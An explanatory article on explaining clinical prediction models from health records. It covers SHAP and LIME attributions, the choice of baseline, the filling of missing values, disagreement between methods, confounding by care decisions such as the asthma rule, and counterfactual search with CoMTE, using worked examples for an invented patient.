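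Brown and colleagues describe a study by Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser in a paediatric intensive care unit, which found that doctors looked for insight into the patient's condition and nurses for information they could act on directly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, reviewed 22 studies and found that professionals mostly wanted explanations of the individual case. But their review also includes a study of rural clinics in China, where a better explanation would not have helped doctors much because they had little time for the software and often lacked the equipment or medicines to follow its recommendations.

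The invented patient's night nurse may need to know whether to call a doctor now. The doctor who comes needs to know whether the alert reflects something new or only the pneumonia already under treatment.

### Seven requirements

Together, these studies support seven requirements for explanations of record data. Brevity and a link to action have the broadest support. Only three small studies support grouping related variables, and two of them tested versions of the same system. The examples and the patient are invented.

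| Requirement | Example for the invented patient | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Patient context | Creatinine of 150, next to the normal range and her usual value | Participants in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* asked for normal ranges |
| Direction and size | "Respiratory rate raised the score by 0.64" | Most participants in the study by Brown and colleagues wanted the top features with their importance values |
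| Change over time | "Respiratory rate has risen from 18 to 24 since noon" | Intensive care staff told Tonekaboni and colleagues that they wanted to see the change behind a prediction |
| Related variables grouped | Creatinine and urea together under "kidneys" | Van Dort and colleagues found this wish in three studies |
| Uncertainty and missing data shown | "Only one lactate test, taken last night" | Clinicians interviewed by Tonekaboni and colleagues treated certainty as part of the explanation |
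| Brevity | Three or four reasons, with the rest on request | Brown and colleagues found large majorities for short attributions and short rules |
| A link to action | "Consider repeating the lactate test" | Van Dort and colleagues found a wish for actionable information in eight studies |

### Where the requirements conflict

A short explanation can be less credible. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians’ Voice*, interviewed Dutch clinicians about explanations for tabular records and found that importance scores, which researchers often praise for their simplicity, may become hard to believe for that reason. The usual solution is a layered display, with a short summary first and the details a click away. Eight of the 15 German participants wanted some combination of explanations, and one proposed showing the SHAP chart by default and counterfactuals on request. The difficulty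 is deciding what to put on the first layer, because a doctor who answers an alert at three in the morning may never open the second and would then miss any warning there about missing data.

Grouping features also makes an explanation shorter, but it can hide the direction and size of each feature's effect. Suppose the invented patient's creatinine adds 0.70 to her log-odds and her raised urea subtracts 0.50. A single "kidney" bar would show +0.20 and look unimportant, although both values strongly influenced the score. A doctor who saw only that bar would have no reason to ask why raised urea made the patient appear safer.

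Doctors need different explanations for checking a prediction than for acting on it. A patient's age does not help a doctor find something to treat, and Tonekaboni and colleagues advise against highlighting age where it would not change what staff do next. But a doctor checking a score needs to know if it is high mainly because the patient is 68. A display that showed only factors staff can change would mislead her about why the score is high.

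Counterfactuals are risky because they come closest to describing an action. Brown and colleagues showed their participants an example in which the changes that took the patient out of the top 5% included giving less oxygen. The model has learned that patients on less oxygen tend to be less ill. A nurse who took the display as advice would turn down the oxygen of a patient who needs it.

Clinicians also tend to trust explanations that match what they know, but complain when those explanations teach them nothing new. In several of the studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed, staff accepted explanations more readily when the contributing features fitted their clinical knowledge. One clinician, shown an unfamiliar biomarker, wondered whether the system was producing nonsense or had found something that doctors did not know. Yet a German internist dismissed the two-value rule with "I already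 knew that". An accurate explanation of a faulty model should look strange, so developers who adjust the display until clinicians stop objecting may remove the only visible sign of the fault.

Showing uncertainty gives staff more to read. Some of the Toronto clinicians suggested hiding predictions whenever the model was unsure, but the software would then show the fewest predictions for unusual patients and those with few measurements. Several AI experts in the Dutch interviews proposed pop-up warnings for patients outside a model's intended use, but some clinicians expected that colleagues would not read them.

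Simple numbers are just as hard to provide. Van Dort and colleagues recommend whole-number percentages, because negative percentages and contributions that did not add up to 100 confused clinicians. However, a value that lowers the risk needs a minus sign or an equivalent, and many attributions are in log-odds, not percentages. Separate lists headed "raises the risk" and "lowers the risk" would at least remove the minus signs while still showing the direction of each contribution.

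## How much each value contributed to a prediction

The contributions on a clinician's display come from an attribution method, which compares the patient's score with a reference score and divides the difference among the patient's values. This is easy if the model only adds up weighted features, but harder if features interact, because the effect of one value then depends on the others. SHAP and LIME, the usual methods for tabular data, handle interactions differently from each other. Both leave choices to the developer that can change the contributions and even reverse their signs.

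### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the proceeds of a game fairly among players who cooperate. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on earlier attempts to apply this rule to predictions and released the SHAP software. The features are the players, and the proceeds are the difference between the patient's score and the reference score. The Shapley value of feature *i* is:

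φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

*M* is the number of features. *S* is any group of features that leaves out *i*, including the empty group, and |*S*| is the number of features in it. *v*(*S*) is the model's output given only the features in *S*, so the second bracket is the change in output from adding feature *i*. The first bracket is a weight equal to the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! is 1. Σ means adding up the products for every possible group *S*.

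Two of the invented patient's values are enough to show the calculation. In the earlier examples, each extra breath per minute added 0.08 to the log-odds. Suppose now that it adds 0.08 only for patients on ordinary air, and 0.15 for patients on extra oxygen. The reference patient takes 16 breaths per minute on ordinary air.

| Values the model has | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Neither | −3.00 |
| Respiratory rate of 24 | −2.36 |
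| Extra oxygen | −2.20 |
| Both | −1.00 |

Two features can be added in two orders, each with a weight of 1/2. The respiratory rate adds 0.64 if it comes first and 1.20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.92. Oxygen adds 0.80 if it comes first and 1.36 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.08. The two values sum to 2.00, which is the rise from −3.00 to −1.00 and corresponds to an increase in risk from 4.7% to 27%.

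Lundberg and Lee call this exact sum local accuracy. They proved that among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values also have two other properties, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that an absent feature gets zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, whatever the other features' values are, that feature's attribution cannot fall. The proof assumes that *v* is given, so it does not specify how to compute a model's output from only some of its inputs.

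A single number per feature also doesn't show how the features interact. Here the two values together add 0.56 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley calculation assigns half of this to each. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) shows how to report the interaction separately. In this example, that gives 0.64 for the respiratory rate, 0.80 for the oxygen and 0.56 for the combination. In a model of chronic kidney disease, this kind of breakdown showed that a high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more when urea was also high.

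### How LIME differs

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a simple linear formula to altered copies of the patient's data. Copies less like the original get less weight, and the formula can use only a limited number of features. The developer chooses that limit and how quickly the weight shrinks as the copies become less similar.

The four rows of the table can serve as the copies, with a weight of 1 for the patient herself, 1/2 for each copy with one value changed, and 1/4 for the copy with both changed. The best-fitting linear formula then assigns 1.01 to the respiratory rate and 1.17 to the oxygen. These add up to about 2.2, more than the 2.00 that the model added, because a linear formula cannot reproduce the interaction. If the weights shrink much faster, the results approach 1.20 and 1.36, the effects of changing each value alone.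 LIME therefore describes how the score responds to changes close to this patient, while the Shapley value divides up the whole difference between her score and the reference score.

Lundberg and Lee showed that the kind of fit LIME uses produces Shapley values if its weights are replaced with a particular set. This method is called KernelSHAP. It gives the most weight to copies that keep almost all or almost none of the patient's values. With four features, a copy that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 1/4, and a copy that keeps two has a weight of 1/8. LIME instead gives the most weight to the copies nearest the patient. Both methods usually use a random sample of copies, so a second run can give slightly different numbers.

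### Why SHAP is fast on trees

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every group of features. eCARTv5 has 97 features, which form about 1.6 × 10²⁹ groups, too many to evaluate. Lundberg and colleagues found a faster method for models made of decision trees. When a model adds up the outputs of its trees, each feature's Shapley value is the sum of its values for the individual trees, so the software can handle one tree at a time. Each path through a tree tests only a few features, and the others cannot affect where it ends. The algorithm therefore follows each path once and counts how many groups of each size would lead to its end.

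The tree method's computing time grows with the number of trees, times the number of leaves per tree, times the square of the depth. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time for the basic explanations of their kidney disease data, and more than three years for the interactions. The tree method uses no random sampling, so the same model and patient always give the same numbers. This is a good reason for its popularity on health records, although retraining the model can still change the explanation.

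### The choice of baseline

A creatinine of 150 µmol/L is high for a general ward but low for patients on dialysis, whose kidneys can no longer clear it. An attribution compares a patient's value with a baseline, so the choice of baseline determines which of these comparisons it makes. For a model that only adds up weighted, independent features, Lundberg and Lee calculate each feature's contribution as its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the feature's average.

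Real models often level off at extreme values. Suppose the invented model adds 0.01 to the log-odds for each µmol/L of creatinine above 80, up to a maximum of 1.50 at 230. The patient's creatinine of 150 then adds 0.70, and its attribution is 0.70 minus the amount the baseline value adds.

| Baseline | Typical creatinine | Worth on the model's scale | Attribution for 150 µmol/L |
|---|---|---|---|
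| General ward patients | 80 | 0 | +0.70 |
| The patient's own usual value | 145 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| Dialysis patients | Above 230 | 1.50 | −0.80 |

Her blood test, the model and her score are the same in all three rows. A doctor will probably look for a kidney problem after seeing "+0.70" but not after seeing "−0.80".

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, argue that this dependence on the baseline is not a defect, because changing the baseline changes the question being answered. They see a fault only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present one result as the only correct one. They cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues on Integrated Gradients, a related method for neural networks, in which switching the baseline from zero to the average reversed the sign of most features' contributions.

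Hospitals can easily overlook the baseline because it comes with the software. If a dialysis unit installed the invented model with the general ward as its baseline, nearly every patient would get +1.50 for creatinine, and staff would learn nothing new from the display. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that an "average" patient may also be unlike any real one. The patient's own usual value would often be the most useful baseline for a doctor who wants to know what has changed, but some patients lack the earlier results it requires.

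### When two values carry the same information

Most models need a complete row, so the software has to fill in any value it treats as absent. Marginal filling takes the value from background patients, regardless of the patient's other values. Conditional filling estimates a likely value from the patient's other values. The two methods give the same results if the features are independent, but the results can differ for related features such as creatinine and urea.

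Suppose, as an extreme case, that urea is a perfect copy of creatinine in the hospital's data, the model uses only creatinine, and the patient's creatinine adds 1.0 to her log-odds.

| Values the model has | Added log-odds, marginal filling | Added log-odds, conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Creatinine only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Urea only | 0 | 1.0 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Shapley value of creatinine** | **1.0** | **0.5** |
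| **Shapley value of urea** | **0** | **0.5** |

The difference comes from the row in which the software has only urea. Marginal filling puts in an ordinary creatinine, so the score stays at the reference. Conditional filling puts in a high creatinine to match the urea, so the score rises by 1.0. Under conditional filling, urea therefore adds 1.0 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, for an average of 0.5. Creatinine also averages 0.5.

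Creatinine and urea levels are correlated but not identical. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) derives the conditional Shapley values for a linear model with two features. If the model uses only creatinine, with a weight of 1, and both values are one standard deviation above average, creatinine gets 1 − ρ/2 and urea gets ρ/2, where ρ is their correlation. With a correlation of 0.6, urea would get 0.3 even though the model doesn't use it.

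Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider this result a mistake. They use an example with the same structure to argue that an unused input should get zero. In their view, an explanation is about what happens when someone changes an input to the software, and changing the urea field would not change the prediction. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional filling and used marginal filling only as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues reject that definition and think marginal filling is correct.

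Rozenfeld reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. With two features, such as creatinine and urea, conditional Shapley values equal the average of the attributions under two causal assumptions, that creatinine drives urea and that urea drives creatinine. Neither assumption is true in a patient with failing kidneys, because creatinine and urea both rise when the kidneys stop clearing them.

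The main objection to marginal filling is that it creates patients who could not exist. Rozenfeld, who still prefers the method, gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. With hospital data, marginal filling might combine a very high creatinine with the urea of a healthy patient. This is harmless if the model does not use urea, but a model that uses both was not trained on such patients, and its output may be meaningless. Aas, Jullum and Løland, and separately Frye and colleagues, therefore argue for conditional filling.

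*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional filling should depend on the purpose of the explanation. The researchers used data from 25,535 people in a US health survey to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model did not use body mass index, so marginal filling gave it zero credit. Conditional filling gave it some credit because it is correlated with the features the model did use. Giving it credit is misleading for someone who wants to know how the model works, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a model indirectly uses a characteristic the developers left out.

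Two further experiments in the same paper support this division. In a model of loan defaults, changing the features that marginal filling ranked highest lowered the predicted risk much faster than changing those that conditional filling ranked highest. The other experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional filling found more of the 40 genes because it shared credit among genes that carry similar information. *DynSHAP* (2026) explains that marginal filling estimates what the model would predict if someone changed only this value, while conditional filling estimates what it would predict for a realistic patient with this value.

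Marginal filling usually suits a doctor checking an alert better, because she wants to know about this model. A researcher looking for markers of disease has more reason to choose conditional filling. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes a third option that uses a diagram of how the features affect each other in the body, but someone has to draw that diagram correctly.

It is often hard to tell which version a study used. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used software default to marginal filling, yet *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. Two charts labelled "SHAP" may show different quantities. In the example above, grouping creatinine and urea under "kidneys" in the display would avoid the problem, because their total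 is 1.0 in both versions.

### How much explanations of clinical tables disagree

*Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on records from two major Australian hospitals. The preprint, *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023), gives the details. One set of models used adult ward patients' vital signs to predict a "red flag" alert for deterioration within eight hours. The other used children's administrative records to predict readmission within 30 days.

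The researchers trained gradient-boosted trees and neural networks five times each. They explained both types of model with SHAP, and also explained the networks with Deep Taylor decomposition, which traces a network's output back through its layers to its inputs. They counted how often all the methods and runs agreed on the most important features for a patient.

| All methods and runs agreed on | Adult deterioration | Child readmission |
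|---|---|---|
| The top feature | 84% | 55% |
| The top two, in any order | 20% | Under 1% |

These figures probably overstate how much the explanation methods themselves disagree, because trees and networks may rely on different features. Vital signs also overlap, so two different lists can describe the same deterioration. Even so, a nurse who saw three reasons on a screen would often have seen a different three if the developers had chosen another model or method. SHAP explanations of the trees and the networks agreed on whether the leading feature raised or lowered the risk in at least 97% of cases, but across all features agreement fell to 58% for the adults and 41% for the children.

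For correctly predicted alerts, the researchers also checked whether the top feature matched the vital sign that later triggered the alert. They matched in 48% of cases for SHAP on trees, 69% for SHAP on networks and 73% for Deep Taylor decomposition. SHAP on trees did worst largely because it often ranked length of stay first, which cannot trigger an alert. When the researchers excluded cases where an administrative feature ranked first, the match rate was 75% to 80% for all three methods. The trees may have relied on length of stay, so this check does not test whether the explanations were faithful to the model.

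*A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2024) compared SHAP and LIME on models that identified people with a past heart attack, and found that both methods' explanations depended heavily on the choice of model and on correlated features. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* used 353,680 records to compare feature rankings from SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy falls when a feature's values are shuffled. The highest correlation between any two rankings was 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Permutation importance measures a feature's value for accuracy across all patients, not its share in one patient's score, so there was no reason to expect its ranking to agree closely with those from SHAP and LIME.

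Some of the variation comes from the explanation software alone. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) ran KernelSHAP and LIME repeatedly on one fixed classifier. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than KernelSHAP. Patel also replaced exact ages with age bands, as many medical tables do. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but in 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the bands, the SHAP values changed substantially while the class stayed the same. The order of the features barely changed. If clinical tables behave the same way, a display should present the order with more confidence than the exact numbers, even though many clinicians want the numbers.

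A common check is to use two attribution methods and trust the features they agree on. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* compares the top five features from SHAP and LIME, because LIME can rank features differently each time it is run on the same patient. This can catch errors caused by random sampling. However, when features are correlated, both methods may combine values that no real patient could have, and they can then agree on a wrong answer. Sarpong and Commey say some disagreement is unavoidable, citing a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy even a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

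### Finding errors in a model

Brankovic and colleagues concluded that the explanations were not reliable enough to guide treatment but could help developers find faults. Developers can look at thousands of explanations, in which random variation tends to average out, and can test a suspected fault by retraining the model, whereas a doctor treating a patient has only one explanation to go on.

Lundberg and colleagues trained a model on a year of hospital data to predict how long procedures would take, then simulated three years of use. The full dataset had 147,000 procedures and 2,185 features. They used SHAP to divide each prediction's error, rather than the prediction itself, among the features to see which ones were making the model worse.

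The researchers first swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the error attributed to room 6 changed abruptly when it happened. The method then found two problems that the researchers had not introduced. A temporary configuration fault in the record system had corrupted data on general anaesthesia. A feature for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, had also gradually come to reduce the model's accuracy, because new technology and staffing had changed how long one treatment for it took.

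This kind of monitoring has to wait until the true outcome is known. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) instead monitors changes in the attributions, which a hospital can do straight away. Such a change shows that the model is using its inputs differently, but it doesn't show whether the predictions have become worse.

Attributions can also expose a shortcut before anyone uses a model. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was closely linked to the outcome. This fault would be obvious if the ID appeared among the reasons for a prediction. Their own text classifier distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on header words such as "Posting" and "Host".

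A plot makes it easier to find a shortcut that has a medical name, such as the invented model's possible response to lactate orders. A developer could plot the SHAP value of lactate against the test result for every patient. If lactate added about 0.4 whether the result was normal or high, the model would probably be responding to the order rather than the result.

Published studies could make more use of these possibilities. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found that 64 studies reported some form of explanation, most often SHAP, but usually only as a ranking of features across all patients.

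### What an attribution leaves out

A value can contribute to a prediction without causing the condition. In one study of gangrenous cholecystitis, a severe gallbladder infection, SHAP highlighted low potassium or sodium, which was present in 87.7% of patients with the condition and 48.1% of the others. *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis*, a review of models for the condition, says that researchers should not call this a newly discovered risk factor, since it may reflect how ill the patients already were, their treatment or when staff took the blood samples.

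An attribution does not measure confidence in a prediction. Suppose the developers trained the invented model on 50,000 admissions, of which only twelve resembled this patient's. Her Shapley values would still add up exactly to her score, as they would if thousands of admissions had resembled hers or if the score were wrong. Running the software again shows how much the attribution varies between samples, but not how far to trust the prediction. A doctor who wants to know that needs a separate estimate of the model's uncertainty.

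## When an explanation describes the care and not the disease

An attribution can describe a model exactly and still reflect staff decisions more than the patient's condition, because a health record contains both. As Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) point out in *Biases in electronic health record data*, the date on a diabetes code is the day a doctor made the diagnosis, not the day the disease began. A high white blood cell count enters the record only if someone ordered the test. Models use this information about care because it helps predict what happens next, and column names rarely show which features contain it.

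### The asthma rule

The best-known case comes from a US project in the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The project also tried a program that learned if-then rules, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

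The rule matched the data. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

An example with invented numbers shows why the rule was dangerous. Suppose that 20% of asthma patients with pneumonia would die if they stayed at home, that 6% die in intensive care, and that 11% of other pneumonia patients die under their usual care. The records show the 6% death rate because hospitals sent hardly anyone with asthma home. A model trained on those records ranks asthma patients as safer than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital sent them home because of that ranking, 20% of them would die.

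The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma fault, but they decided against using the neural networks on patients because they worried about faults they had not found. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received more intensive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody would have noticed. They went ahead with logistic regression, which had made the same mistake about asthma, because they could see the negative weight and change it.

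Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 46 features for 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) had died. They trained an additive model, which adds up readable curves, on 9,847 patients and tested it on the rest. It scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect the same cause, that these patients receive earlier and more aggressive care.

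Each repair has a drawback. If developers delete the asthma column and retrain the model, related columns such as wheezing may take over part of its effect. If they set the asthma contribution to zero after training, the model gives asthma patients the same risk as otherwise similar patients without asthma, which is still too low if asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They can set a positive contribution by hand, but they can't get the right number from the records. They can also count every asthma patient in the training data as having died, but, as Caruana and colleagues say, this confuses care with death.

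In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the care they normally get. It needs repair only before someone uses it to decide on that care. If the invented patient's display showed "asthma −0.4", the number could be faithful to the model and correct about past patients, but it would not be a reason to watch her less closely.

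### What a test order reveals

Agniel and colleagues measured how much of this information laboratory tests carry. They took 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals within one year and checked whether the record listed them as alive three years later. For each of 272 common tests, they first looked only at whether the patient had had the test, ignoring the result. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having had the test had a statistically significant association with survival for 233 tests (86%). For 211 of these, the tested patients were more likely to die. The other 22, which included cholesterol tests that doctors typically order at routine check-ups, were associated with a lower risk of death.

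The researchers then compared each test's result with its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same kind). For 174 tests, the result or the timing improved on a prediction of survival from age, sex and race. For 118 of these (68%), the timing predicted survival better than the result did.

White blood cell tests show how an explanation can describe the care and not the disease. Patients with a normal count at 4 am were less likely to be alive three years later (85.4%) than patients with a high (91.4%) or low (93.0%) count at 4 pm. Doctors mostly see sick patients in the middle of the night, so a blood test at that hour is a bad sign even when the result is normal. Whether the patient was staying in hospital explained only some of the difference.

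The researchers deliberately limited each model to one kind of test, so timing probably matters less in a model with dozens of other features. Some laboratory values also vary naturally over the day. And survival over three years is a different outcome from deterioration within 24 hours. But the finding does not seem limited to long-term survival, because timing also predicted readmission within 30 days better than the result did for 56 of 70 tests.

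Sicker patients also have more data. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients whom anaesthetists classed as having life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients.

Agniel and colleagues found that for some tests, including lactate, the result was more informative than the timing, although the two together predicted best. The invented model uses both. Compared with having no test, a lactate order at night adds 0.5 to the invented patient's log-odds, and her normal result subtracts 0.3. If her risk started at 10%, the order alone would raise it to 15%, and the normal result would then lower it to 12%.

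A display that combines the effect of ordering a lactate test with the effect of its result shows "lactate +0.2", even though the result was normal and the whole increase comes from someone being worried enough to order the test. A doctor would probably take this to mean that the patient's lactate was slightly high. Two lines, "lactate ordered at night +0.5" and "lactate result normal −0.3", would make the source of the increase clear. If the doctor ordered the test herself, she could then see that part of the alert merely reflects her own suspicion, so she should not treat it as a second opinion.

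A test order's contribution to a score also depends on local habits. If the hospital began to test every pneumonia patient's lactate at night, the invented model would add 0.5 to each of their scores, although none of them would be sicker. Repeating a test can have a similar effect. In the Boston data, among patients with a normal white blood cell count taken less than a day after a previous count, only 78.9% survived three years. A model that has learned such a pattern may raise a patient's score because a doctor responded to an alert by ordering another test.

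### Values that nobody measured

*Characterizing and Managing Missing Structured Data in Electronic Health Records* notes that missing values often outnumber recorded ones. A missing test result may mean that no doctor saw a reason to order the test, or that another hospital did the test and kept the result.

Developers can handle a missing value in several ways before they train a model, and each leads to a different explanation. They can enter a special code, such as 0. They can use imputation, which replaces the blank with an estimate, such as the average result. Or they can add a missing-value indicator, an extra column that records whether anyone measured the value.

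| Method | What the model receives for an untested patient | What the explanation can show |
|---|---|---|
| Special code | Lactate 0 | One number that mixes the order with the result |
| Imputation | An average lactate | A contribution from a value nobody measured |
| Imputation plus indicator | An average lactate and "not tested" | Separate numbers for the order and the result |

The pneumonia data used 0 for anything that staff had not measured or had assumed to be normal, so 91% of the patients had a heart rate of 0. Caruana and colleagues noticed the problem because the model's curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. They then found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. An attribution in which "heart rate 0" lowers a patient's risk makes no medical sense unless the reader knows that 0 means "probably normal". A missing urea value also lowered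 the predicted risk, presumably because doctors do not usually order the test for patients who look well.

Imputation often hides the effect of ordering a test without removing it. If the software enters exactly 1.5 for every untested patient, a decision-tree model can single out that value and associate it with healthier people. More elaborate estimates do not fully solve this. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a separate neural network that fills in whichever of 39 laboratory values are missing, but the prediction model could still partly recover the pattern of which tests staff had done. An explanation would then attribute the influence of that pattern to the laboratory values.

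An indicator shows whether the test was ordered, so it is usually the better choice for a display. But it creates a problem for SHAP, because marginal filling may combine "not tested" with another patient's lactate result, which cannot occur. The attribution split between the indicator and the lactate value then depends partly on how the model responds to impossible rows.

Expiry limits can also be confusing. eCARTv5 discards a lactate result after 24 hours. If the invented model did the same, the patient's score would fall by 0.2 the following night because the result had expired, not because she had improved.

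### How software searches for a counterfactual

Records of care cause even more trouble for counterfactual explanations, because these explanations describe changes to values, and some of those values are treatments. Brown and colleagues used a counterfactual method called CoMTE in their comparison of explanations. Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* to help engineers find out why software had flagged a fault in a supercomputer.

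CoMTE does not invent new values. It looks in the training data for a donor, a similar case for which the model correctly gives the desired output, and copies some of the donor's variables into the case it is explaining. For each variable it copies, it replaces the whole course over time. If *x* is the patient's data and *d* the donor's, the changed version is:

*x*′ = (*I* − *A*)*x* + *Ad*

*A* is a grid of zeros, except for a 1 on the diagonal for every variable that comes from the donor. *I* has a 1 in every place on the diagonal. Each variable therefore comes entirely from the patient or entirely from the donor. The search tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

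*L* = [max(0, τ − *f*(*x*′))]² + λ max(0, *k* − δ)

Here *f*(*x*′) is the model's probability for the desired output, and τ is the target probability, which Ates and colleagues set at 0.95. The number of copied variables is *k*. There is no penalty for up to δ copied variables, and λ sets the penalty for each one beyond that. Ates and colleagues chose δ = 3 because people can take in only a few reasons at once.

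Checking every combination of variables would take too long, so CoMTE can use a greedy search, which tries each variable on its own, keeps the one that helps most, and repeats until the output changes. A faster alternative starts from a random combination and keeps making small changes that reduce the loss. The software tries several donors and reports the best result.

The invented patient can illustrate the greedy search. Her respiratory rate of 24 breaths per minute and her extra oxygen gave log-odds of −1.00. Suppose the alert fires above a risk of 15%, and the donor took 18 breaths per minute without extra oxygen.

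| Version of the invented patient | Log-odds | Risk | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −1.00 | 27% | Yes |
| Donor's respiratory rate of 18 | −1.90 | 13% | No |
| Donor's ordinary air | −2.36 | 8.6% | No |

Either change would stop the alert. The search keeps the change to oxygen because it lowers the risk more, and then stops. The explanation reads: "There would be no alert if this patient were breathing ordinary air."

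Each copied course comes from a real case and is realistic by itself, but the mixture may not be. For example, the changed version of the invented patient breathes ordinary air but keeps the blood oxygen level she reached with extra oxygen. *M-CELS (2024)* also criticizes CoMTE for changing a variable's entire course when a short stretch might be enough. But Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025) argue in *GenFacts* that plausibility matters more than keeping the number of changes small, and people rated their more plausible counterfactuals the most interpretable. Their data were hand gestures and handwriting, though, and few people could judge an altered set of vital signs as easily as a misshapen letter.

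A common safeguard is to let a counterfactual change only values that can change in practice. *Generating Sparse Counterfactual Explanations For Multivariate Time Series (2022)* treats this as a condition for validity. The restriction rules out counterfactuals that make the patient younger, but it still allows ones that lower supplemental oxygen, because a nurse can turn it down in seconds.

### Why less oxygen lowers the predicted risk

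In the example from Brown and colleagues, four changes lowered the predicted risk. Three of them, a lower heart rate, a lower respiratory rate and higher blood pressure, describe a patient who is doing better. The fourth, less delivered oxygen, is a treatment decision, but the chart drew all four in the same way.

The model correctly links receiving less oxygen to lower risk. This link can exist even if oxygen helps every patient, as the made-up example of a hospital with 1,000 pneumonia patients shows. The table gives the number of patients who deteriorated.

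| Patients | On ordinary air | On extra oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 36 of 720 (5%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) |
| Severely ill | 10 of 20 (50%) | 54 of 180 (30%) |
| All | 46 of 740 (6.2%) | 56 of 260 (21.5%) |

In both groups, patients on extra oxygen deteriorated less often than patients without it. Across the whole hospital, they deteriorated more than three times as often, because staff gave oxygen mainly to the severely ill. A model that cannot distinguish the two groups will associate extra oxygen with deterioration. Real models can partly distinguish them using respiratory rate and other measurements. But a nurse who turns up the oxygen has also seen how hard the patient is working to breathe, which the features may not record.

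If a nurse turned down a severely ill patient's oxygen, the model's score would fall even though the patient's actual risk would rise from 30% to 50%.

### What would justify advice

A prediction answers the question "How often do patients like this one deteriorate?" Advice needs the answer to another question: "How often would they deteriorate if we changed the treatment?" Statisticians write the second as P(*Y* | do(*a*)), where *Y* is the outcome and do(*a*) means that someone sets the treatment to *a* instead of merely observing it. If severity, *s*, is the only thing that affects both the treatment and the outcome, the answer is:

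P(*Y* | do(*a*)) = Σ P(*Y* | *a*, *s*) × P(*s*)

The sum runs over the levels of severity. In the invented hospital, 80% of patients are mildly ill and 20% are severely ill. If everyone received extra oxygen, 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 30% = 8% would deteriorate. If everyone breathed ordinary air, 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14% would. Extra oxygen therefore lowers the risk, although in the raw comparison the patients who received it deteriorated more often.

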